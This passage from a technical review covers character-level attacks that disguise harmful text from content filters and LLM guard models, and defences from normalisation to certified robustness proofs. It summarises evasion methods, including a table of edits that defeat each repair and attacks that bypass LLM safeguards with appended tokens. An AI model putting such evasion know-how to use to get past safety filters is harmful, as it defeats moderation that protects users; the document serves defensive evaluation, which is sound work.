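The AutoMod and Chinese results differ partly because the tests measured different quantities. The AutoMod test began with phrases that the filter always blocked, so every change of decision counted as a loss. The Chinese test included texts that the models already got wrong, and some of those decisions became correct by chance, which offset some of the losses. Of the decisions that were right at first, AutoMod lost between 58% and 100% and the language models lost 24%.

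The remaining gap probably has to do with how the filters reach their decisions. A filter that depends on particular words can fail when someone misspells them, while a large language model can often work out the word from the sentence, as GPT-4o mini did in the experiment by Fillies and colleagues. AutoMod also has to decide within moments during live chat, which may rule out using a large model.

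None of these tests used an automated search such as DeepWordBug. Hosseini and colleagues came closest, since they could see the scores, but they chose their edits by hand and didn't look for the most damaging ones. The other teams altered each text by rule, regardless of the filter's response. Their averages therefore apply to an attacker who makes only one attempt. The Chinese benchmark has six altered versions of each text, and an attacker who could try all six would do better than the published average.

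The type of edit matters in a similar way in English and Korean. Both AutoMod and HateBERT handled spellings that keep the pronunciation best, and had more trouble with edits that break up a word or insert symbols. This is probably because many systems split text at spaces and punctuation before tokenising it, so an edit to either can make a whole word unrecognisable. The agreement is only rough, because HateBERT had trained on such edits and AutoMod may not have, though its training isn't known outside Twitch.

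A high score on ordinary text doesn't predict robustness. XLM-R and BERT both lost their lead under attack. The same caution applies to newer detectors, including the one in *Calling the Bluff* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to recognise harmful conversations even when the wording changes. It has an average F1 of 0.93 over five categories of harm on 9,000 test dialogues, but that figure doesn't measure how much its performance drops when someone alters the spelling. Yu and colleagues also tested it on pairs of dialogues that end with the same message but need different labels, and it almost never labelled both correctly.

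Larger models aren't reliably safer. When Wang and colleagues replaced parts of characters throughout a text with symbols from other scripts, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview kept 92% of its correct decisions. Intern-S1-Pro, whose published version has a trillion parameters, kept 43%, while its relative Intern-S2 Preview, with 35 billion, kept 66%. The two DeepSeek models kept 63% and 67%, although one is more than five times as large as the other. The test used only 157 texts, so chance could explain that gap. Altıntaş and colleagues also found little benefit from size when they held the tokeniser constant.

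All twelve models in the Chinese test were general language models following a moderation prompt. Many companies instead screen messages with a guard model, a language model trained for this task and often much smaller. The Chinese results may not apply to guard models, because results varied more between models than between types of edit. The attack by Geh and colleagues on LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma, which changed only how the text was split into tokens, gives some reason for concern about guard models.

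## Repairing a filter and testing the repair

A team whose filter does badly in a test can normalise the text before classification, change the classifier's training, or replace the classifier with one that reads text differently. Normalisation is a sensible first step because it leaves the classifier unchanged. Each repair has a drawback, often that the filter flags more harmless texts, and an improvement measured with the old attack can shrink when someone attacks the repaired filter.

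### Normalisation

Unicode often allows several ways to write the same text. The letter é, for example, can be one character or a plain e followed by an accent mark. The standard form NFC joins the two into one character, and NFD separates them. NFKC joins them too and also replaces decorative letters with plain ones, which greatly reduced the losses of one model tested by Altıntaş and colleagues. Most programming languages can apply any of these forms in one line of code.

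A look-alike table handles characters that NFKC does not change. It maps digits, symbols and letters from other scripts to the Latin letters they resemble, and the filter applies it before classification. This turns a Cyrillic а in "amateurish" back into a Latin a. The filter also deletes invisible characters such as the zero-width space, which can split a word for the tokeniser without readers noticing.

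All these steps can damage harmless text:

| Harmless text | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| her gold lamé dress | removing accents | her gold lame dress |
| great night, booking code B4D | digits to letters | great night, booking code bad |
| see you in room 101 | digits to letters | see you in room lol |
| ресторан (Russian for "restaurant") | Cyrillic to Latin | pecтopaн |
| a screen of 60 m² | NFKC | a screen of 60 m2 |

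The first two changes could make the cinema's filter hold back friendly reviews. The surname of the mathematician Gabriel Lamé would become "lame", just like the description of the dress. The Russian word becomes a mixture of six Latin and two Cyrillic letters that the tokeniser has probably never seen, so the score for a Russian review becomes unpredictable. Deleting invisible characters harms Persian text, because many ordinary Persian words contain one of them.

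The team can limit the damage by replacing Cyrillic letters only in words that also contain Latin ones. This repairs "amateurish" and leaves "ресторан" alone, but it misses English words written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, such as "peace". The team can also classify both the original and the normalised text and use the higher score. This keeps the filter from misreading the Russian review as harmless, though "booking code bad" still raises a false alarm. Replacement tables also can't restore missing letters.

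*Modeling the Attack* (Sai Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues, 2025) also uses normalisation to detect tampering. Its classifier, which estimates whether a language model wrote a text, receives the text and measurements of how much normalisation changed it, including the Levenshtein distance. Under a mixture of character-level attacks, it detected 91.2% of machine-written texts at a false positive rate of 1%, while a classifier trained on altered texts detected 59.3%. When the attack used only look-alike characters, the figures were 92.1% and 43.5%.

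The test set contained only about 109 human-written texts, so a false positive rate of 1% means roughly one text. The classifier that Sai Teja and colleagues used for comparison was trained on altered versions of machine-written texts but not of human-written ones. If the new classifier was trained the same way, it may have learned that heavily altered text comes from a machine. A content filter that learned this shortcut would flag people who spell badly. Sai Teja and colleagues leave for future work the case of an attacker who tries to keep the measured change small.

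### Spelling correction

A spelling corrector can restore missing and swapped letters. Pruthi and colleagues put a neural network in front of the classifier that reads the whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position. For each word, the network receives the first letter, the last letter and the letters in between without their order, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" produce the same input. They trained it on film reviews with random typos added.

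The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It can keep a word outside that vocabulary as typed, pass it to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or replace it with the neutral word "a". The table shows the results for BERT on film reviews. The error rates in the second column come from a separate test with a typo in almost every longer word.

| Treatment of unknown words | Words restored wrongly | Accuracy without attack | One edit | Two edits |
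|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recogniser | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Keep as typed | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Second recogniser | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Replace with "a" | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The version that restored words best was not the most robust. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, which they define as the number of different inputs that reach the classifier divided by the number of misspellings tried. Sensitivity was 30% when the recogniser kept unknown words, 15% when it passed them to the second recogniser and 11% when it replaced them with the neutral word. With the neutral word, an attacker who tries 100 misspellings gets about 11 different chances to fool the classifier.

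Replacing unknown words lowered accuracy by two points on ordinary reviews. It lowered accuracy by five points on a second task, detecting paraphrases, because the recogniser changed correctly spelt names. The problem would be worse for an abuse filter, because the recogniser would replace a new insult missing from its vocabulary with "a" before the text reached the classifier.

The corrector's results also depended on the attack. Pruthi and colleagues allowed one or two edits per review. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, attacked the same kind of corrector with up to one edit in every word, and average accuracy across six language tasks fell from 78.2% to 35.3%.

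### Robust encodings

Jones and colleagues propose giving codes to the classifier instead of corrected words. A program sorts the 100,000 most frequent words into groups, each with one code, and the team trains the classifier on the codes. A misspelling receives the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. For example, both "at" and "aunt" can turn into "aut", so "aut" gets the code of "at", the more frequent word.

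If all words shared one code, misspellings would change nothing, but the classifier would learn nothing either. If every word had its own code, the classifier could distinguish them all, but a misspelling would often get another word's code. To balance the two, the program merges groups as long as this raises

Φ = γF + (1 − γ)S.

S measures stability and equals −Σ ρ(w)n(w), where ρ(w) is the frequency of word w and n(w) is the number of different codes that w and its misspellings can receive. F measures how well the codes keep words apart and equals −Σ ρ(w)d(w)², where d(w) is the distance between the word's vector and its group's frequency-weighted average vector. Setting γ = 0.3 gave the best robustness on film reviews.

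"The movie was miserable" has more than 431 million versions with at most one edit per word and the first and last letters of each word unchanged. But each word has few possible codes, and for 66% of the film reviews in the test, all permitted versions produced the same row of codes. A program can therefore usually check all the possible codes, so the accuracy of the encodings in the next table holds against every permitted edit. The other figures under attack come from a limited search and may be too high.

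| Film reviews, up to one edit in every word | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8% | 8.7% |
| BERT trained on random typos | 92.2% | 17.1% |
| Spelling corrector and BERT | 89.6% | 53.2% |
| Robust encodings and BERT | 83.1% | 80.7% |

The encodings are by far the most robust, but they also misclassify the most unaltered reviews: 17%, against 10% for the corrector and 6% for plain BERT. Over all six tasks, their average accuracy without an attack was 76.1%, compared with 86.2% for plain BERT. This is probably because different words can share a code. Deleting one letter can turn both "dull" and "doll" into "dll", so the two words may end up in one group, and a filter would then treat a mention of a doll the same way as the word "dull".

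The result covers only the permitted edits. It doesn't apply if someone changes the first letter, makes two edits in a word, inserts a space or uses look-alike characters from other scripts. To handle look-alikes, a team would need to normalise the text first.

### Training on altered texts

The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) distinguishes two ways to train a classifier against misspellings. One builds the harmful changes into a particular model's training objective, and the other adds altered texts to the training data. Jones and colleagues point out that the usual gradient method for the first approach doesn't work with BERT, because a misspelling can change the number of tokens. Adding altered texts works with any classifier and needs no extra step when the filter runs.

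The gains from retraining a classifier on successful attacks vary widely. Pruthi and colleagues repeatedly attacked their BERT classifier and retrained it on the attacks that succeeded. Its accuracy under a one-edit attack rose only from 45.8% to 47.0%, and under a two-edit attack it fell from 24.6% to 20.2%. The classifier had learned the altered training texts well but couldn't handle misspellings of new words.

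Bespalov and colleagues had much better results with a classifier that labels tweets as harmless, offensive or hateful. After they trained it on texts from five attacks, the success rate of a sixth fell from 72% to 6%. Average recall over the three labels on unaltered tweets also fell, from 71% to 64%. Their attack mixes synonyms with character edits and picks some edits at random, while Pruthi's tries every permitted edit, so their result is weaker evidence of how a classifier would handle a determined search for misspellings. Bespalov and colleagues also suggest that the sixth attack may resemble the five used in training.

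A classifier can still miss many texts altered by an attack it saw in training. At a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier that Sai Teja and colleagues trained on altered texts detected 98.7% of machine-written texts with invisible characters, 84.3% of those with deleted letters and only 43.5% of those with look-alike characters.

Kurita and colleagues show why a higher detection rate alone can mislead. They added altered comments to BERT's training data, using the same rules and list of toxic words as in the test. On Wikipedia comments with character changes, the detection rate rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, but the F1 score fell from 0.600 to 0.588, which implies about 60% more false alarms. The classifier still became slightly better at ranking comments, as the chance that a random toxic comment scored higher than a random harmless one rose from 91.1% to 92.2%. On tweets the gain was much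 clearer, with the detection rate rising from 31.3% to 52.9% and F1 from 0.446 to 0.618.

The training also made the classifier worse on ordinary text. After BERT was trained on both character changes and added harmless passages, its F1 on unaltered Wikipedia comments fell from 0.685 to 0.653. Its detection rate hardly changed (91.4% before, 90.4% after), so most of the loss came from false alarms, which rose by about 15%. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the classifier adapted too closely to the artificial changes. They also warn that the method requires knowing which words and changes the attacker will use. Altered texts written by real users might help, if the team can collect enough of them.

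### Models that read characters, bytes or images

A team can also replace the classifier with one that doesn't split words into learned pieces. The byte-level model in the 2025 experiment by Altıntaş and colleagues coped well with accidental typos, but Pruthi and colleagues found no such advantage when an attacker chose the edits. One edit lowered the accuracy of their character-reading classifier from 70.3% to 32.6%, while a similar classifier that reads whole words fell from 79.2% to 58.6%. The word-reading model treats all unknown strings alike, so most misspellings of "beautiful" give the attacker the same result. The character-reading model receives a different input for each misspelling, so the attacker has more ways to change its output.

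A model that reads images of letters might deal with look-alikes directly. In *PIXEL-KWS*, Arigala, Gundluru and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in a system that checks whether a recording contains a keyword typed by the user. The system draws each character as a grey image of 16 by 16 pixels and converts the image into a vector, so a Cyrillic а gets nearly the same vector as a Latin a. They compared it with an otherwise identical system that looks up a stored vector for each character. The figures below are equal error rates on the harder test, measured at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common.

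| Typed keyword | Stored vectors | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Look-alikes from other scripts | 40.9% | 20.8% |
| Digits for letters | 36.0% | 31.7% |

The images caused no loss on unaltered keywords and roughly halved the error rate for look-alikes, although neither system had seen the new symbols in training. They helped much less with digits, because a 4 doesn't look much like an a, and they probably wouldn't help with missing letters. The result comes from matching short keywords to speech, so it doesn't show how well an image-reading content filter would classify whole messages. In the Chinese test by Wang and colleagues, models given images likewise did better on symbols from other scripts but worse on characters split into their parts.

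### Attacking the repaired filter

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete and with knowledge of how it works. Rerunning the old attack is a weaker test. If the team wrote its table of look-alike characters from the old altered texts, the table will undo every look-alike in them, which shows only that it works on the examples it was written from.

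Adaptive tests can still be too weak to expose a defence's flaws. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) bypassed all thirteen published defences it examined, although their inventors had tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks. Often the inventors had reused an attack designed for another defence without changing it enough. The successful attacks were simpler than the inventors' own, but each had to be adjusted to the particular defence, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. These defences were against small numerical changes to inputs, not changes in spelling, but the reasoning also applies to text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) bypassed twelve recent defences for language models, most of them in over 90% of attempts, although the original tests had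 found attack success rates near zero for the majority.

Tramèr and colleagues also advise attacking the whole defence, including any preprocessing, and looking for the part on which it depends most. For a content filter, the tester can ask what each repair leaves unchanged or gets wrong:

| Repair | What to try | Example from a film review |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike table | edits that the table cannot reverse | dull → dll |
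| Spelling correction | misspellings that are words themselves | boring → bring |
| Robust encodings | edits outside the permitted set | boring → bo ring |
| Training on swaps and deletions | other kinds of edit | boring → borrring |
| Reading images | edits that change the word's shape | tired → tird |

Combining repairs closes some of these gaps but can create others. For instance, if the corrector runs before the look-alike table, it may change a word containing a Cyrillic letter into the wrong word, which the table can't undo. Only a test of the whole filter will find such errors.

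### The retest

Before starting the repair, the team should set aside some texts and some kinds of edit for the retest. For example, it can train on swaps and deletions and keep insertions and spaces for the retest. It needs separate texts because a classifier may recognise "tierd" from training and still fail on a misspelling of a word that was never altered in the training data. The set of harmless texts should include names, codes, other languages and ordinary typos, since the repair is most likely to make the filter flag these wrongly.

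The tester first adjusts the threshold so that the repaired filter has the same false positive rate on unaltered harmless texts as the old one. Suppose the filter from the earlier example, which flagged 25 of 500 harmless texts, flags 45 after the repair. The tester raises the threshold until it flags 25 again, and runs every attack at this new threshold. With only 500 harmless texts, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 5% runs from about 3% to 7%. With 5,000 it runs from 4.4% to 5.6%, so a larger set lets the tester match the two filters' false positive rates more precisely.

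Then the tester runs the attacks against the complete filter. Each altered version passes through normalisation and correction before the classifier scores it, just as it would in use, and the search responds to the new scores. Both versions of the filter face the same edit types, limits and query budget, and for each the tester also designs attacks that exploit its particular weaknesses. With invented figures, the detection rates might be:

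| Test at a false positive rate of 5% | Old filter | Repaired filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered harmful texts | 90% | 88% |
| Altered texts saved from the first test | 36% | 80% |
| The same search, run again | 36% | 62% |
| The search with the reserved edit types added | 33% | 54% |
| All attacks combined, text by text | 30% | 46% |

The filter appears to improve by 44 points when tested on the saved texts, but it improves by 16 when tested against the combined attacks. The saved texts are still useful for checking that later updates don't undo the repair.

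Readers also have to check the attacks that succeed against the repaired filter. The search may need more edits to get past it, and then a larger share of the altered texts will be unreadable. Applying the old rejection rate to these texts would make the filter seem weaker than it is.

If the team uses the results to change the filter again, the reserved edits and texts no longer count as unseen. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares a final adaptive attack to an evaluation on test data, which loses its value once developers have used that data to improve the model. The next retest therefore needs new texts, at least one kind of edit the team hasn't used before, and an attack designed for the changed filter.

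## Proving that a limited number of edits cannot change the decision

Even a careful retest can miss an edit that changes the classifier's decision. A robustness proof shows that the decision stays the same for every version of the text within a stated number of edits, including versions nobody has tested.

The certified radius of a text is the largest number of edits for which the proof shows that the classifier's decision cannot change. The certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least r. For a filter, the same share calculated over harmful texts alone is more useful. If a filter catches 440 of 500 harmful texts, and 300 of those 440 have a certified radius of two or more, its certified detection rate at two edits is 300 out of 500, or 60%.

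A classifier's accuracy against the worst possible edits can't be higher than its accuracy under attack or lower than its certified accuracy. A text without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable, as Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* A proof can fail even when no permitted edit would change the decision, so the two accuracy figures can be far apart.

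### Deleting characters at random

Randomised smoothing, a leading technique, uses an ordinary classifier to label many randomly altered copies of an input, then returns the most common label. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) adapts this technique to edit distance by deleting each character independently with probability p to make each copy. The certificate applies to the whole procedure, not to the classifier inside it. Developers usually train that classifier on texts with random deletions, because it would otherwise classify them poorly.

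The proof compares the original and altered reviews after deleting the same random positions from both. Suppose a visitor changes "dull" to "dvll" in the review "dull plot and tired jokes". If the changed letter is deleted, the two copies are identical, so the classifier must give them the same label. If the visitor replaces r characters and each position is deleted independently with probability p, all the replaced characters are deleted with probability p^r.

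Let q be the probability that a random copy of the original gets the winning label. A copy of the altered text can miss that label only if the matching copy of the original missed it too, which has probability 1 − q, or if at least one replaced character survived, which has probability 1 − p^r. In the worst case these two events never coincide, and the altered text's share of the vote is still at least

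1 − (1 − q) − (1 − p^r) = q − 1 + p^r.

Inserted and deleted characters have no counterpart in the other text, so Huang and colleagues align the two texts along their longest common subsequence, the longest series of characters that both contain in the same order. They show that the bound holds for any mixture of r insertions, deletions and substitutions. With insertions alone, for example, there is a probability of p^r that all r new characters are deleted, which leaves a random copy of the original. The share is therefore at least q × p^r, which is never below q − 1 + p^r.

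The program can't know q exactly, so it uses a cautious estimate m, a lower confidence bound. With two labels and a threshold of 0.5, the label is safe as long as m − 1 + p^r is at least 0.5, or p^r ≥ 1.5 − m. Taking logarithms reverses the inequality, since log(p) is negative, and the certified radius is the integer part of

log(1.5 − m) / log(p).

If m is 0.95 and p is 0.90, the formula gives 5.67, so the certified radius is 5. The altered text is guaranteed at least 54% of the vote after five edits, but only 48% after six. Raising p to 0.99 increases the radius to 59, but leaves the classifier with only 1% of the characters.

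Even if every copy gets the winning label, the radius can't exceed log(0.5)/log(p), which allows 6 edits at p = 0.90 and 68 at p = 0.99. To certify even one edit, the program must delete at least half the characters.

This is a serious problem for short messages. At p = 0.99, 78% of the copies of a 25-character review are empty. The classifier has to give all empty copies the same label, so every review of that length gets that label, whether it praises the film or not. This would make the filter useless, even though its certificates would be valid.

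A filter can give up some robustness for harmless texts to gain more for harmful ones. If it flags a text when a share t of the copies look harmful, the certified radius for a flagged text is the integer part of log(1 + t − m)/log(p). With p = 0.90 and m = 0.95, lowering t from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the radius for flagged texts from 5 to 13. A harmless text then needs 80% of the vote to stay unflagged, so its radius falls to 1. This suits a content filter because few people try to get harmless text flagged. However, a lower threshold can raise the false positive rate.

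### The confidence level

A 25-character review has more than 33 million possible deletion patterns, so the program draws a random sample. It uses one set of copies to choose the winning label and a second set to calculate m. The experiments in *CERT-ED*, which extends the method to more than two labels, used 1,000 copies for the first step, 4,000 for the second and a confidence level of 95%.

If 3,825 of the 4,000 copies get the winning label, the observed share is 95.6% and m is about 95%. If the program uses only 100 copies and 96 get the winning label, m is about 91%, and the radius at p = 0.99 falls from 59 to 52. If m is below the threshold, the program abstains, and the operator has to decide what happens to the text.

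A 95% confidence level means that, for each text, the chance that m exceeds the true value is at most 5%. Among 1,000 texts, an average of up to 50 certificates could therefore rest on a value of m that is too high. Attackers may not be able to flip those labels, but the proof doesn't rule it out. Raising the confidence level to 99.9% would reduce the average to at most one and, in the example with 4,000 copies, lower the radius only from 59 to 58.

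Besides measuring certified accuracy on a test set, an operator can calculate the certified radius of each incoming text. Suppose the filter labels a review harmless with a certified radius of three. Every text within three edits of it gets the same label, so a disguise of three edits or fewer can't be why the review got through. Reviews with a smaller radius could go to an employee.

### Experiments with random deletion

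Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del with a classifier that separates malicious Windows programs from harmless ones. An edit changed, inserted or removed one byte. The last column of the table gives the ceiling from the formula above.

| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy without attack | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes |
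| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

The median radius is at or near its ceiling in every row, so a more confident classifier would hardly raise it, but deleting more bytes would. The method's headline result is a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes. The method suits computer files because they are long. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the median radius was about 0.06% of the file size, which implies a typical file of about 250,000 bytes. The classifier therefore still had more than 1,000 bytes to classify, far more than there are in most messages that a content filter checks.

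For text, *CERT-ED* splits the input into words at spaces, deletes whole words, and counts the radius in words. The classifier is RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. The table shows the deletion rate chosen for each collection.

| Texts | Average length | Words deleted | Accuracy of ordinary RoBERTa | Accuracy with CERT-ED | Median radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
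| News topics (AG-News) | 38 words | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 words | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 228 words | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 words | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 words | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

The median radius is two for film reviews and six for spam emails, although both have almost the same average length and deletion rate. *CERT-ED* suggests that accuracy fell most on reviews because their label can depend on single words such as "not", and this probably keeps the radius small too. Spam tends to contain many signs that it is spam, so most copies keep enough of them to be recognised. An abusive comment whose meaning depends on one word may also have a small radius.

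An earlier method, RanMASK, hides random words behind a placeholder instead of deleting them. It certifies only against substitutions, so its guarantee no longer holds if an attacker inserts a single word. On four of the five collections, CERT-ED is more accurate than RanMASK and its typical certificate covers more texts. The exception is the collection of short news items. Hiding words preserves the length of a text, which may help when the text is short.

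The fixed deletion rate is a compromise between long and short texts. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) increases the rate with length. For a text of n words, the basic version deletes each word with probability 1 − k/n, which leaves about k words on average, but the probability never falls below a set minimum. With k = 20, the rate is 80% for a text of 100 words and 95% for one of 400.

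An attacker who adds or removes words also changes the deletion rate, which complicates the proof. For each possible radius, the program therefore checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions and calculates the worst result. On four collections, the mean certified radius was on average more than 50% larger than with the earlier methods, while accuracy without an attack fell by at most two points.

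Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That increase corresponds to only about five more certified edits. Each additional word can go in hundreds of places and come from a vocabulary of many thousands, so one more certified edit adds between six and seven orders of magnitude in CERT-ED's results.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. With 5,000 copies per text, a platform that receives 10,000 messages would have to run its classifier 50 million times. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose running the full certificate on only a few hundred representative texts. Their program uses these results to set the minimum score that the classifier must give a single random copy of a new text before the program can approve that text. On average, at most 5% of all future texts should be approved with a label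 that an attacker has flipped.

They compared this shortcut with CERT-ED on the news topics of AG-News:

| Radius | Certified accuracy, CERT-ED | Certified accuracy, shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| 1 | 84.7% | 66.3% |
| 2 | 75.2% | 43.6% |
| 3 | 60.3% | 23.5% |
| 4 | 38.2% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 4.5% |

The shortcut's figures are for insertions only, so it covers fewer kinds of edit as well as fewer texts. Its 5% limit applies to the average error rate across all messages, which is a weak guarantee for a content filter. If 1% of messages are harmful, attackers could get every one of them approved without breaking the limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate can exceed the limit for rare classes. They suggest using the shortcut where some errors are tolerable, for example to decide which inputs need the full certificate.

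### Limiting how fast the score can change

*Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents LipsLev, which calculates an upper bound on how much one character edit can change the classifier's scores and needs no random copies. Let g be the winning label's lead over the runner-up for a given text, and let G be an upper bound on how much one edit can change this lead. After r edits the lead is at least g − rG, so the certified radius is the integer part of g/G. If the lead is 2.6 and G is 1, two edits can't change the label, but three might. If there are more than two labels, the program repeats the calculation for each rival and takes the smallest result.

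A small enough G is hard to obtain. The program calculates G by finding the largest change that one edit can cause in the vectors that represent the characters, then multiplying it by the most that each later layer can amplify a change. For a classifier trained in the usual way, the product is far too large. One such classifier labelled 89.0% of short film reviews correctly, but its G was about 2,850 and the program could not certify any of its decisions. During training, Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by the most that the layer can amplify a change. This keeps G at or below 1, but it made the classifier much less accurate.

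Their best results on AG-News come from a classifier that labels 74.80% of unaltered texts correctly. They also attacked it with Charmer, which searches for character edits using fewer queries, and they tried every possible version with one edit.

| AG-News | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack with Charmer | 62.20% | 46.47% |
| Accuracy when every version is tried | 62.07% | not feasible |
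| Accuracy verified by LipsLev | 38.80% | 13.93% |

In the exhaustive test, about 62% of the texts withstood every possible one-character edit, but LipsLev could certify only 39%. The attack missed very few vulnerable texts. For two edits, the share of texts that withstand every possible change is known only to lie between 13.93% and 46.47%.

Unlike random deletion, LipsLev doesn't rely on sampling, so its certificates need no confidence level. It is also faster, taking about a hundredth of a second per text, while trying every edited version took 29 seconds. But the classifier in these experiments has a single convolutional layer, which processes a few neighbouring characters at a time. The method doesn't yet work for transformers, the networks behind BERT and current language models, because there is no upper limit on how much they can amplify a change in their input, and because one edit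 can change how the tokeniser splits a word.

Like random deletion, LipsLev does better on longer texts. The AG-News items it certified for one edit averaged 259 characters, while those it couldn't certify averaged 228. On short film reviews, the best verified accuracy at two edits was 1.83%.

### Guaranteeing only that harmful text stays flagged

The methods described so far certify every label. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certifies only the label "harmful". Its procedure, erase-and-check, screens prompts sent to a language model. It was designed to counter attacks that append nonsense text to a harmful request to bypass the model's safeguards.

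In its simplest form, the procedure removes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. It runs an ordinary filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker appended no more than d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request. So if the filter flags the original request, the procedure also flags the attacked prompt, whichever tokens the attacker appended.

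The certified detection rate equals the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts, so certification requires no random sampling and the tester doesn't need to run an attack. The rate was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task, though the second figure comes from only 120 prompts. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful prompts that the filter misses in their original form.

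The procedure can raise the false positive rate, because each additional check could flag a harmless prompt. With d = 20, Llama 2 still passed 97% of harmless prompts and DistilBERT 98%. The problem grows if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. To cover three tokens inserted at separate places, the procedure must check every way of removing up to three tokens. A 25-token prompt then requires 2,626 checks, including one of the full prompt. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the procedure would flag 93% of harmless prompts of that length.

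Real checks of almost identical texts aren't independent, so the increase is much smaller. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT to recognise harmless prompts with missing parts, and it still passed 99.2% of them when the procedure removed up to six tokens. But each prompt then took 28 seconds to check. A faster variant that checks only a random 30% of the shortened versions caught more than 90% of prompts with appended attacks but offers no guarantee.

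Erase-and-check covers only additions. Applied to single characters, it could undo stray letters, dots and spaces, such as the dot in "du.ll". But it can't restore the missing letter in "dll" or reverse the substitution in "dvll". It would also be slow, since covering three inserted characters in a 280-character message would take about 3.7 million checks.

### Text combined with an image

A harmless caption and a harmless picture can make a hateful post together. Separate certificates for the text and the picture are not enough for such posts, because each certificate holds only if the other part stays the same. Small changes to both might get the post past the filter even if neither exceeds its own limit. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, derive a single certificate for both. They randomly replace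 tokens in the text, add random noise to the picture, and calculate the worst combined effect an attacker could achieve.

Delattre and colleagues tested the combined method with LLaVA-Guard, a filter for text and images, on 400 posts that the filter flagged only when it saw both the text and the image. Among the 100 posts for which either the text-only or the combined method gave a useful certificate, the combined one covered an average of 3.07 appended tokens. When the attacker could change existing tokens instead, the average was only 0.33, so a typical certificate covered no changes. They explain that changing one or two tokens is often enough to switch the filter's decision.

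These results depend on a very low threshold. The filter flags a post if more than 0.0046% of its random copies, or about one in 22,000, look unsafe. This makes it easy to certify that a post stays flagged, but a harmless post could also be flagged if a few of its copies happened to look unsafe. The team checked that image noise alone didn't cause this. Smoothing made the filter less accurate on unaltered inputs, mainly because of random changes to the text. Certifying one post took about 500 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, which is too slow for live moderation.

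### Constant labels and disguised phrases

Even a wrong label can have a certificate. For example, a 4,000-character email may contain one abusive sentence of 40 characters. If the program deletes 99% of the email's characters, each copy keeps, on average, less than one character of that sentence. The classifier would probably call nearly every copy harmless, so the email would receive a large certified radius for the wrong label. Certified accuracy excludes such errors because it counts only correctly labelled texts, but an average radius over all texts may include them.

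A large certified radius can force a classifier to make mistakes. "The plot is now good" and "the plot is not good" are one edit apart but need different labels. If the classifier had a certified radius of one for either review, it would give both the same label and get one wrong. Huang and colleagues make the same point about whole words with "He likes cat" and "He hates cat". An accurate classifier's certified radius must therefore be smaller than the distance to the nearest text that needs a different label. Edit distance doesn't distinguish edits that disguise a text from edits that change its meaning, so *AdaptDel* lists its reliance on edit distance as a limitation.

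An attacker who wants to disguise a phrase may need more edits than a certificate can cover. Replacing every letter of "tired jokes" with a look-alike takes 10 edits, and people can still read it. Doing the same to the whole review, "dull plot and tired jokes", takes 21. The table shows how much of the text random deletion would have to remove to certify different numbers of edits, if m is 0.95 and the threshold is 0.5.

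| Edits to cover | Characters deleted | Characters left of 25 | Characters left of 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 11 | 126 |
| 3 | 82% | 5 | 51 |
| 10 ("tired jokes") | 94.2% | 1–2 | 16 |
| 21 (the whole review) | 97.2% | 0–1 | 8 |

A classifier cannot judge a film review from one or two random letters, and 16 scattered letters from a 280-character message are hardly more useful. The radii of 59 edits or 137 bytes are possible only for texts long enough to remain recognisable after the program deletes nearly all of their characters. LipsLev's results on news items stop far below 10 edits, and its verified accuracy there is 13.93% at two edits.

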